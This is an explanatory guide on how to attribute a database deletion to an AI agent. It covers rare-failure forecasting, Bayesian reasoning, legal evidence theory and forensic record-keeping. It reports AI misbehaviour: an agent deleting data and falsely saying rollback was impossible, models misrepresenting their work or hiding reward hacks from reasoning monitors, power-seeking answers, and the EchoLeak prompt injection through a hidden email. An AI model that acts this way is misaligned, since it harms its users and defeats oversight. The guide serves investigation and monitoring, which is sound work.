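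In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five newer OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the rates with recorded rates from ChatGPT. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the recorded rate. Williams and colleagues, using three of those models, found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

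The public forecasts were much worse for behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll identified six such categories, including calculator hacking and misrepresenting completed work, and found errors about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat has little material that could elicit those behaviours. In about two-thirds of the conversations they sampled, the user wrote only one or two messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. An investigator could use WildChat for a rough idea of how often a chatbot produces harassment, but it would be a poor guide to how often a coding agent deletes data.

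Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning text either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for the deception-related categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because the final answer often gives no sign of the doubts the model left out.

### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

A simulation can count only the failures that occur in it. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe in one conversation out of every 10 million. A simulation of 1 million conversations would contain 0.1 such failures on average, and the chance of seeing at least one is

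1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

so the researchers would probably see none. If the real service then handled a billion conversations, it would produce about 100 catastrophes.

A simulation with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, researchers need a sample about three times the average number of conversations between failures. For the one-in-10-million failure, that means about 30 million conversations. With Sheahan and Carroll's sample of 100,000, the method could reliably detect only failures that happen more than about 3 times per 100,000. OpenAI says it can't expect its simulations to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

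New kinds of misbehaviour must occur at an even higher rate to be detected, because the audit has to identify them. Williams and colleagues reported that GPT-5.4 had brought no new kind of misalignment, meaning none above about 2.9 cases per 100,000 responses. This limit depends on the assumption that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 responses.

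### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A test with no failures may still contain near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to forecast failures too rare to have happened yet. For each request in a test, they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model will respond with the bad behaviour. A request with a p of 1 in 10,000 would look safe even to a tester who tried it a hundred times.

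They then forecast how high the highest p will be among a much larger number of requests. They first convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like record floods, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ. The researchers find a (which is negative) and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n requests, the highest score should be near the level that one request in n exceeds, so they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve:

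ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Converting this score back gives the forecast probability, p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The formula implies that −log p shrinks by the same proportion whenever the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose 1 in 100 test requests has a p above 0.01%, and 1 in 1,000 has a p above 0.1%. Then −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 requests, reduce it to 3.89, so the worst of those requests should have a p of about 2%. Someone who sent that request 50 times would get the bad response about once on average.

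Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, first with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% over all the sizes they tried. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

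They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts. The average error for the worst prompt was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does with real tools.

These tests have two other limits. To save computing, most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways. The test requests and the "deployment" requests also came from the same source, so the researchers didn't test what happens when users start asking for different things.

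### What later research found

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) addressed the first limit by estimating the probability of any response that a grader considers harmful. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, collected those answers, and weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside investigators rarely have for commercial models.

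Their results show how much a single try can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took its most likely response to each. After 10,000 tries per request, it had answered 74% of them at least once. Innocent-looking rewording could also change the probability of an answer by several orders of magnitude. Even so, their forecasts were reliable when they used 30% of a set of reworded requests to predict the worst of the other 70%. They had divided the set at random, so this was another test that involved no change in what users ask for.

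Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, gave the straight-line method a harder test. Using real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the typical forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the actual probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Each forecast used only 44 test prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used, so these figures shouldn't be read as the method's usual error.

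Schwarzer and Niekum give two reasons why such forecasts can be too low. The scores may not follow a straight line beyond the range of the test, or the test may lack a rare kind of request that real users send, which a line fitted to the other requests can't reveal. If that kind makes up 1 in 10,000 requests, a test of 1,000 would not include it about 90% of the time, but it would almost certainly appear among 100,000 real requests.

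On several other measures from WildChat, such as response length, the forecasts were instead too high on average, so a developer can't correct them by always adding the same safety margin.

A more basic problem with other methods for rare failures is that their probabilities may have little to do with what real users ask. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can estimate the probability of very long responses with as few as 200 queries, but the prompts are artificial strings of word fragments. The researchers warn against treating the results as rates in actual use. The meaning of any published probability of a rare failure likewise depends on which requests it covers.

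### What a correct rate leaves open

A recorded rate can also be wrong, because the grader that measures it can make mistakes. In deployment simulation, the same grader produces both the forecast and the recorded rate, so the two can agree even when both are wrong. If the grader missed half of all harassment in both the simulation and the real service, the forecast would look accurate, but the true rate would be twice the recorded rate.

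Graders can also make mistakes that affect one model more than another. OpenAI's forecast showed GPT-5.5 fabricating facts more often than GPT-5.4, but the company suspected some of the increase came from grading errors. It removes identifying details from conversations before grading, and thought this might be making honest answers look fabricated. For other kinds of deception, the grader relies on reasoning text in which the model reveals what it is doing. If a future model revealed less in its reasoning, its recorded rate could fall even if it deceived just as often.

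Even a perfectly accurate rate doesn't show which conversations contain the behavior. GPT-5.4's recorded rate for lying about tools implies about 207 cases in every 100,000 responses, but someone would still have to search the responses to find them. The grader's labels could help, since the rate was calculated from the responses it flagged, but they cover only a sample.

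## Work out what a low rate says about one incident

Suppose the vendor's rate is right because the tests matched the retailer's system and the grader made no mistakes. The investigator still has to work out how much that rate shows about what happened to one database on a particular Tuesday. The arithmetic is simple, but it needs some numbers that the vendor's test report won't contain.

### What a clean test rules out

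Say the vendor ran the agent 10,000 times and it never wrongly deleted a database. As with a simulation that contains no failures, this only puts an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, one run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

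p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is about 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder aimed particularly at surgeons, takes the rule from Hanley's 1983 paper *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a complication can be 95% confident only that the complication rate is below about 10%.

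For the vendor's 10,000 runs, the limit is about 1 in 3,300. At that rate, 2 million customer sessions a year would produce about 600 wrongful deletions, or more than one a day. One failure in the test would have raised the limit only to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 2,100, so a perfect score is weaker evidence of a low rate than it looks.

The true rate may of course be far below the limit. Suppose it is one in a million. The test then comes out clean 99% of the time, but the chance of at least one deletion in 2 million sessions is

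1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^2,000,000 ≈ 86%

A clean test followed by a deleted database is therefore roughly what to expect from a very reliable agent with a lot of customers.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but 10,000 runs might be 100 tasks repeated 100 times each. If the agent deletes databases because of something in the task, such as a misleading table name, repeating a harmless task adds almost no information. The effective number of runs is then closer to 100 than 10,000, which would put the limit at about 3%.

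The formula also assumes that the testers sampled the same mix of work that customers do. Suppose 1% of real sessions involve live tables with names like "old_orders", and the agent deletes them in one in ten of those sessions. Those sessions alone would bring the overall failure rate to 1 in 1,000, three times the supposed limit. A test without such tables would not reveal these failures, however many sessions it included.

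### Who else could have deleted the database

If the vendor's agent wrongly deletes a database in only 1 session in 100,000, then at 13:40, before anything had happened, there was a 1 in 100,000 chance that it would delete the retailer's database. The vendor might argue that this is also the chance that the agent did delete it. But after 14:02 the retailer knows that the database is gone, and a deletion by any of the suspects was very unlikely. The investigator therefore needs to compare the agent with the other suspects.

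Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, does this. Let the invented rates of wrongful deletion per session be 1 in 100,000 for the agent, 1 in 200,000 for the two engineers taken together, and 1 in 500,000 for the clean-up script. Assume that each had one session that afternoon, that nobody else could have done it, and that two of them didn't do it at once. Then out of every million such afternoons, 17 end in a deletion, and the agent is responsible for 10 of them:

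P(agent | deletion) = 10 / (10 + 5 + 2) ≈ 59%

The 59% depends only on the ratios between the three rates, so it would be the same if all three were a thousand times smaller. But if the engineers deleted databases ten times as often, at 1 in 20,000, it would fall to 16% even though the agent hadn't changed. The vendor's rate is therefore of little use here until somebody estimates the same rate for the engineers and the script, and no system card gives the engineers' rate.

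Some easily checked facts change the answer a lot. If the script didn't run that day, the agent's share rises to 67%. If the script ran but both engineers were on a flight without internet, the agent's share rises to 83%. Leaving out another possible suspect, such as an intruder with a stolen password, makes all the other shares too large.

Using the cautious 1 in 3,300 limit as the agent's rate overstates the probability that the agent did it. With that rate for the agent and the same rates for everyone else, the probability rises to 98%, even though the limit comes from the vendor's perfect score. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that upper bounds chosen to be conservative can backfire in later calculations like this one.

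Trying to assume nothing about the rate doesn't help much either. If the investigator treats every possible rate as equally likely before the test, the average estimate after 10,000 clean runs is about 1 in 10,000, and the agent's share is 93%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, halves the estimate and lowers the share to 88%. These shares are high mostly because 10,000 runs are too few to reveal much about events this rare. A clean test would need about 300,000 runs to support even an upper limit of 1 in 100,000.

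Winkler and colleagues recommend being "candid" instead of conservative, which means using all available information to set the starting estimate. For the agent, that would include what happened to the vendor's other customers. Even then the result is imprecise, because the typical forecast error in OpenAI's comparison, a factor of 1.5, would put the agent's share anywhere from 49% to 68%.

### What a log entry adds

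Now suppose the scaffolding logged the agent's commands. The log contains a delete command with probability 0.95 if the agent deleted the database, and with probability 0.001 if it didn't. The second case could happen if the agent requested a deletion that never reached the server.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here with odds. The odds that the agent did it start at 10 to 7. Finding the command multiplies them by 0.95/0.001, or 950, which gives 9,500 to 7. Finding no command multiplies them by 0.05/0.999, or about one twentieth.

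| What the investigator finds | Probability of finding it if the agent did it | Probability if it didn't | Probability that the agent did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 59% |
| A delete command in the log | 0.95 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| No command, in a log that captures 95% of actions | 0.05 | 0.999 | 7% |
| No command, in a log that captures 60% of actions | 0.40 | 0.999 | 36% |

The last two rows differ only in how complete the log is. Logs miss actions for many ordinary reasons, so the investigator has to find out how much this one captures before treating a missing entry as evidence that the system didn't take the action.

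A logged command makes most disagreements about the starting probability unimportant, since even someone who began at 1% would end up at 91%. The result depends much more on how easily the log could contain a false entry. If an engineer could send commands through the agent's account, so that a false entry would turn up one time in five, the same log entry would raise 59% only to 87%. An hour spent finding out who can use that account is probably more useful than a day spent refining the 59%.

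A second record can strengthen the case further only if it can be right when the first is wrong. A transcript that the scaffolding built from the same log repeats the log's mistakes, so multiplying by 950 again would count the same evidence twice.

### Whether 59% is enough to blame the agent

In an ordinary civil lawsuit, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely than not to be true. Since 59% is more than half, it might seem that the retailer could win without anyone opening a log. Most people find that uncomfortable, and philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about whether the discomfort is justified.

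In *The Probable and the Provable*, Cohen (1977) imagines a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, only 499 of whom paid. There were no tickets, and no witness can say who climbed the fence. The organisers sue one spectator, and on these facts the probability that he didn't pay is 0.501. Cohen thinks it would be plainly unjust for the spectator to lose. The same reasoning would work against every other spectator, so the organisers could collect 1,000 admission fees even though 499 people had already paid.

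The vendor could make the same complaint. If 100 retailers lost databases in identical circumstances and all of them sued, the vendor would pay for 100 databases although its agent had deleted about 59 of them.

Cohen blamed ordinary probability, in which the two sides' chances must add up to one, so a weak case wins whenever the other side's is slightly weaker. He wanted courts to use an "inductive" kind of probability that measures the strength of each case separately. He also quoted a Massachusetts judge who wrote in 1940 that a court couldn't find that a new car of unknown colour was coloured just because coloured cars outnumbered black ones that year.

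Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, asks how the evidence is connected to the event. In her example, a weaving taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night. Mrs Smith can't see its colour, but six of the ten cabs in town belong to Red Cab. Thomson accepts that 0.6 is the rational degree of belief that the taxi was Red Cab's. She suspects that people hesitate to hold the company liable because they want "individualized" evidence, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the event.

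A witness who saw a red cab would supply it, because the cab's color would explain what the witness saw. A drunken party that Red Cab had thrown for its drivers that evening would also supply it, because the party would help explain the accident. It could also come from a common cause. If a visibly drunk driver crashed a red cab four blocks further on, the driver's drunkenness would explain both crashes.

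Each of these has a counterpart in the retailer's case. A delete command in the log is like the witness, because the entry would be explained if the agent had sent the command. An instruction from the retailer to "get rid of anything old" is like the party. If the agent wiped a second database ten minutes later after misreading the same list of tables, the misreading would explain both losses.

Individualized evidence doesn't have to make a claim more probable than statistics could. Thomson values it because a verdict based on statistics alone can be right only by luck. Suppose two men independently shoot at a third, one firing 95 pellets and the other 5, and a single pellet kills him. The man who fired 95 is the killer with probability 0.95. Although that might sound like proof beyond reasonable doubt, a jury that convicted him of murder on that basis would be right only by luck, if it was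 right at all. Thomson thinks a just verdict needs something closer to a guarantee, meaning a fact that would not exist unless the defendant had committed the crime, or that would itself have caused the crime.

How sure someone must be that they have that guarantee depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a friend asks whether there is cold chicken in the fridge, remembering that you put some there this morning is good enough. If a wrong answer would cause the friend a terrible loss, you should get up and look. Incident responders can reasonably suspend the agent's password on a 59% suspicion, or a much weaker one, because they can restore it later. But somebody needs to read the log before anyone publishes a finding that the agent destroyed the data.

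Thomson accepts some statistics as individualized evidence. If a company's workforce looks very different from the local population, that suggests the company discriminates in hiring, which would also explain why it turned down a particular applicant. By the same reasoning, a test result could sometimes qualify. If the vendor's test transcripts show the agent repeatedly deleting live tables whose names begin with "old", and the retailer's tables had such names, one defect would explain both the test failures and the loss. A rate of 1 in 100,000 doesn't by itself suggest a cause for either.

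### Would the finding have been different if the agent was innocent?

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two versions of a case in which a bus causes harm. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus. In the other, there is no witness, but the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts readily rely on the witness and usually refuse to rely on the market share, although the probability of error is the same. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher look for the difference in what would have happened if the accused were innocent.

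They explain this with a condition called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person most probably wouldn't have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have identified it as a Blue Bus, but the Blue Bus Company would still have owned 70% of the buses. In the retailer's case, if the script had deleted the database, the log would most probably have been different, but the three deletion rates would have been the same, and a court relying on them would still have blamed the agent.

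DNA evidence also involves numbers, but it seems to pass the test. If the suspect had not been there, the police would very probably not have found matching DNA.

After explaining the intuition, Enoch and colleagues deny that courts should care about it for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their own children. One system convicts only on evidence that gives knowledge of guilt, while the other has looser rules of evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism.

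Their own reason for distrusting statistical evidence is its effect on behaviour. John is standing outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If 98% of the crowd got in without paying and courts convict on that figure, they will convict him whether he pays or not, so the law gives him no reason to pay. They take this idea from Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence, which a defendant also can't change when deciding whether to commit a crime.

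This argument fits a software vendor less well than it fits John. The vendor decides how careful to make the agent, not whether to make each deletion, so a court that assigned blame by rates would reward it for lowering the rate. Enoch and colleagues concede something similar about the bus company, whose important decisions are about precautions and drivers' hours. But a vendor that expected courts to judge it by rates alone would have little reason to keep good logs.

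The debate continues. The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers a related condition called safety, which requires, roughly, that the belief could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*.

### If all evidence is statistical

Strict opponents of this distinction think there is nothing to explain. Thomson quotes the psychologist Michael Saks and his co-author Robert Kidd: "Invariably, all information is really probability information." A witness who is right 70% of the time is wrong about roughly 30 of every 100 buses, so relying on her also means relying on a frequency. The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman was sympathetic to the idea that people prefer individual evidence only because of cognitive biases. The same objection applies to the log, because 0.95 and 0.001 are also rates, which somebody would have to estimate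 by checking how the logging software performs.

Thomson can accept nearly all of this, including that statistics may determine how confident anyone should be that a red cab caused the witness to see red. She also agrees that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than plain numbers. Her point is about which claim that confidence concerns, namely that this cab produced this piece of evidence on this night.

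The distinction matters even to an investigator with no interest in the philosophy, because a rate is the same for every incident. In the example of the 100 retailers, an investigator who has only the rates does best by blaming the agent every time, and is wrong in about 41 cases. With a log that captures 95% of actions, the investigator can blame the agent only where the delete command appears, and is wrong in about 3 cases. With the 60% log, the same policy is wrong in about 24. The logs would still have this advantage if all evidence were statistical, because what they record varies with what happened in each incident.

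The two kinds of evidence also go wrong in different ways. Enoch and colleagues cite the philosopher Martin Smith's observation that people accept a mistake based on market share without explanation, but want an explanation when a witness is wrong. If the investigator blames the agent on a 59% probability and the script did it, there is nothing to look into, because 41 mistakes in 100 were expected. But if the log contains a delete command that the agent never sent, either the logging is broken or somebody has tampered with the log, and the investigator can try to find out which.

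A record is not automatically better evidence than a rate. A log that any employee can edit may be weaker evidence than a well-measured rate, so the investigator has to check the log before relying on it.

### What courts allow a rate to prove

Enoch and colleagues suggest that character evidence may be "a kind of intrapersonal statistical evidence", meaning statistics about one person's own past. Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence restricts its use in US federal courts. The committee notes to the rules quote a California commission's complaint that character evidence distracts jurors from "the main question of what actually happened on the particular occasion" and tempts them to reward good people and punish bad ones whatever the other evidence shows. The objections in the notes are that character evidence can cause prejudice, confusion and delay, not that it is worthless.

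A 2006 amendment made it explicit that the rule's exceptions for criminal defendants don't apply in civil cases. So if a court treated the vendor's safety record as character evidence, the vendor couldn't use it to argue that the agent behaved well on Tuesday.

Rule 404 does allow evidence of other acts for other purposes, including opportunity, identity and absence of mistake (House Judiciary Committee, *Federal Rules of Evidence*, 2025). Suppose, by analogy, that the same agent had deleted databases at two other companies. The retailer couldn't use those incidents to argue that it is the sort of agent that deletes databases, but might use them to show that it can get past a confirmation prompt, which bears on opportunity. If the agent had renamed every table before deleting it in both earlier cases, and somebody did the same on Tuesday, that would bear on identity.

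An internal investigator doesn't have to follow these rules, but the worry behind them still applies. People who have just read about two other deletions may not bother to check whether the script ran.

Scientific experts face a similar restriction. *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* (Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin, 2014) separates "framework" evidence, which describes general research findings, from "diagnostic" evidence, which applies them to a particular case. A court can't admit diagnostic evidence unless the framework evidence behind it is also admissible, but good framework evidence doesn't guarantee that anyone can apply it to a particular case.

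Their main example is eyewitness research. Psychologists can tell a jury that witnesses make more mistakes when the culprit has a weapon or is of a different race from the witness. Nearly all of them agree that this research can't show whether a particular witness was mistaken. An expert can't even use it to put the chance that she was right at, say, 27%. Courts have handled this inconsistently. In *United States v. Smith*, the judge let an expert explain the research but not discuss the witnesses. In *State v. McLean*, a North Carolina court approved excluding an expert, partly because he hadn't interviewed the witnesses or visited the scene.

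An engineer who tests agents is in much the same position as the psychologist. The engineer can describe the conditions in which agents like this one delete live data, but needs Tuesday's records to say whether this one did. The warning also applies to the 59%, a probability about a single case that depends entirely on three group rates. Those rates are given in the example, but in a real dispute perhaps nobody has measured how often the engineers delete databases. An investigator who reported 59% without those measurements would be presenting guesses as a diagnosis.

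Lawsuits over toxic chemicals divide the proof in a similar way. *Differential Etiology* explains that the plaintiff first has to prove general causation, that the exposure can cause the injury in anyone, which studies of groups can show. The plaintiff then has to prove specific causation, that the exposure and not something else caused this injury. The vendor's tests are evidence on the first point, and the retailer still has to prove the second.

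### What to use the test result for

Tests are best at proving that something can happen. If the agent deletes a live database in even one trial, that disproves the claim "our agent can't do that", provided that the agent had the same tools and permissions during the incident. No number of clean trials can prove that the agent is unable to do it.

A test rate can also set the starting probability, if the investigator has comparable rates for the other suspects. It is best to write this probability down before reading the logs, so that nobody adjusts it to suit the result. It determines how much more evidence the investigator needs. At 59%, a reliable log entry would be enough for most purposes. At 1%, the same entry leaves a 9% chance that somebody else did it, so the investigator should also get the database server's own record. If the logs are gone, the investigator may have little besides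 the starting probability, and the finding should then probably be that nobody can say who deleted the data.

The test transcripts are often more useful than the rate because they suggest what to check. Suppose that in most of the vendor's failed trials the disk was full, and the agent listed the tables by size before deleting the largest. The investigator can check whether the retailer's disk was full on Tuesday, whether the missing database was the largest, and whether the agent asked for a list of tables shortly before 14:02. If the agent almost never failed in the tests, it makes sense to start with the explanations that are quickest to rule out, for example by checking whether the clean-up script ran that afternoon and whether either engineer was logged in.

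## Secure the records and know what each can prove

Both of those checks depend on records of the agent's run, which can disappear within hours. The retailer itself may destroy some of them. If its engineers restore last night's backup over the damaged database, they may overwrite the traces that would show how the deletion happened. If somebody restarts the agent to ask it what went wrong, the new session may replace the old one.

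Once the damage has stopped, the retailer should therefore make copies. Forensic examiners usually start with whatever will disappear soonest, and the same rule works for agents. The retailer should pause the agent without closing its session, if the software allows that. It should disable the agent's account but not delete it, because the account's settings show what the agent was allowed to do, and copy the damaged server's disk before restoring anything.

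### What to copy first

Ezell and colleagues sort the information an investigator needs into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Pustozerova and colleagues, who focus mainly on attacks on agents, add items such as changes to the agent's memory and the identity it used for each action. The table combines the main items from both, roughly in the order the retailer is likely to lose them.

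| Record | What to copy | Why it may disappear |
|---|---|---|
| State of the tools | The damaged database, the server's log and the latest backup | Restoring the service overwrites them |
| Inputs to the model | Everything the model received at each step, including the system prompt and any web pages | The scaffolding may build the inputs in memory and never save them |
| Agent's memory | Notes that the agent rereads in later sessions | The agent may rewrite them on its next run |
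| Permissions | Accounts, access tokens and approval settings | Responders change them to contain the damage |
| Scaffolding logs | Commands, error messages and the decisions of filters | Software often deletes old logs to save space |
| Model outputs | Reasoning text, tool calls and final messages | The provider deletes its copy after a fixed period |
| Model version and settings | The dated version, the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much outputs vary | The provider redirects the name or retires the version |

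The cause may lie in something the model read other than the retailer's request, so saving only that request and the agent's replies may not be enough. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories described the flaw, but an investigator would need the email, the prompts that the software built from it and the model's reasoning to find out why the model complied. The retailer's agent might similarly have read a database note describing the live tables as "obsolete, safe to drop". Pustozerova and colleagues warn that text like this may exist only briefly, before or during the run, and they want developers to store the agent's full input where nobody can tamper with it.

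The same paper separates the tools an agent had available from the tools it used. The two can differ a lot. Pustozerova and colleagues compare agents to Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. A list of permissions shows that the retailer's agent could delete a database, but to show that it tried, the investigator needs the exact call, with its arguments and the response.

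They similarly distinguish the autonomy that a design allows from the autonomy an agent had at the time. The vendor may truthfully say that its agent can ask for approval before deleting anything, but that doesn't establish that the agent did ask. Somebody at the retailer may have ticked "approve everything" at 13:45, and a copy of the settings made on Thursday may not show what they were on Tuesday.

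It is also easy to miss whose identity the agent was using. An agent can act under its own account or borrow a user's. If the retailer's agent was running under an engineer's login, the database server would have recorded the engineer's name next to the deletion. Pustozerova and colleagues propose that developers record the identity behind every tool call and the whole chain of people and agents the task passed through. If the agent started other agents, their messages and permissions need preserving too.

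Nobody knows in general how much activity before and after an incident an investigator will need, and Pustozerova and colleagues list this as an open problem. For the retailer, a sensible minimum is to keep the records of the whole session from 13:40, plus any earlier session that wrote to the agent's memory.

### From the command to the missing database

Suppose the retailer gets its copies in time, and the transcript contains a tool call at 14:01 to delete a database named "orders". The call shows that the model issued the command, but not that the command ran, because a filter might have blocked it or the scaffolding might have crashed before passing it on.

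An execution record, such as the scaffolding's log or the command-line history, shows what ran. A good one includes the full command, the machine and account it ran on, and the result. The result can still mislead, because some services report success as soon as they accept a request, before they carry it out. If a deletion command returns a time-out error, the deletion may never have started, or it may have finished and only the reply was lost.

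The effect record here would be the server's log of the deletion, along with the disk, where the investigator can check whether the files still exist. If the agent, the engineers and the script all shared one account, the server would have logged the same account name whichever of them sent the command. The investigator then needs something else to connect the deletion to the agent, such as a network address or a session number that appears in both logs. The server's log also would not show why anyone wanted the database deleted.

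Reading the three together can separate explanations that look the same in any one of them.

| Tool call | Execution record | Effect record | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "orders" | Delete "orders" | "orders" deleted, same session | The agent's command deleted the data |
| Delete "orders" | Nothing | "orders" deleted | Somebody else deleted it, or the execution log is incomplete |
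| Delete "orders_copy" | Delete "orders" | "orders" deleted, same session | The scaffolding changed the target |
| Nothing | Delete "orders" | "orders" deleted, same session | The transcript is incomplete, or something other than the model sent the command |
| Delete "orders" | Delete "orders" | "orders" deleted, different session | The agent tried, but another command may have done it |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. An investigator could learn from the first two records that the agent asked for the deletion and that the command ran, and would probably stop there. But if the clean-up script had deleted the database a few seconds earlier, there would have been nothing left for the agent's command to delete.

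When an agent works through a web browser, the log may contain only low-level events, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. It may not record that the agent clicked the approve button, for example. Pustozerova and colleagues call this a semantic gap. If the software saved a screenshot just before the click, that would usually show what the agent clicked. Ezell and colleagues point out that snapshots of the current browser session may not show what the user or the agent agreed to in a previous one.

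No single party is likely to hold all of these records. The vendor probably has the transcript, the retailer has the permissions, and a cloud company may have the server's log. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares the logs of a deployer, the company that runs an agent for its users, with those of a tool provider, such as a bank or a booking site. The deployer's logs show more about how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's logs show more about what the tool did. The provider sees only the requests that reach its own service.

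A record held by the other side is valuable mostly because the party relying on it couldn't have edited it. If the vendor produces a log in which the agent never touched "orders", the retailer has reason to question it. If the cloud company's log shows the same requests with the same session numbers, falsifying the record would have required changing both logs, and the vendor doesn't control both. A record that hurts the party producing it is also more convincing than one that helps, because the vendor, for example, has little reason to add a false delete command to its own log.

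Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent could make this matching easier by attaching an identifier to each request it sends, much as web browsers attach information about themselves. The database server could then distinguish the agent from the engineers even when they use the same password. A plain identifier would be easy to copy, so tying one reliably to a particular agent may require cryptography. Giving the agent its own account would achieve much of this today.

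If the retailer had downloaded an open model and run the agent on its own machines, there would be no deployer's log to ask for. The evidence would be limited to what the retailer had saved and what outside services had recorded.

### Reasoning text and the agent's own account

A transcript also contains what the agent wrote about its own work. An investigator should treat these comments much like witness statements and check them against other records.

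According to Fortune, after a database disappeared in July 2025, Replit's AI agent told Jason Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data. On his account, the agent had deleted the data, as it said, but was wrong that the data could not be recovered. A customer who believed the agent might have given up, or built a new database over the old one and destroyed both the data and the evidence.

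A model questioned after an incident answers from the text in its context, which by then may include an angry customer's accusations, so its confession may just be a plausible reply to them. It can't determine the state of the backups unless it checks them with a tool. Once the retailer has copied the session, it can ask the agent what happened, but it should use the answer only to decide what to check. For example, it can check "I deleted the orders database at 14:02" against the server's log, and "the backup is gone" by looking for the backup.

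Reasoning text is better evidence than a confession in one respect, because the model wrote it before acting, when nobody had accused it of anything. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one OpenAI model to check the reasoning of another, o3-mini, for reward hacking in coding tasks. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how work is scored instead of doing the work properly. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective at catching it than watching only actions and outputs, even when the model doing the reading was the weaker GPT-4o.

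A model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models used hints in their prompts without acknowledging them. Further training by trial and error can increase the use of such shortcuts without a proportional increase in disclosure. When developers reward a model for each step of its reasoning, it can also learn to write steps that look sound to the grader but have little to do with its final answer.

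Researchers can sometimes test whether a written step mattered. One method in the survey makes a model unlearn the content of a step and then checks whether its answer changes. In experiments with four models and five sets of multiple-choice questions, unlearning key steps could change the answer. The survey presents this as evidence that reasoning text is unfaithful, though a changed answer seems to suggest that the model had relied on that step. The method alters the model, so the retailer couldn't use it on a commercial agent.

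Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, unconnected with any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

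Anyone who had judged this model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving while it was getting worse. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the silence in the other run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

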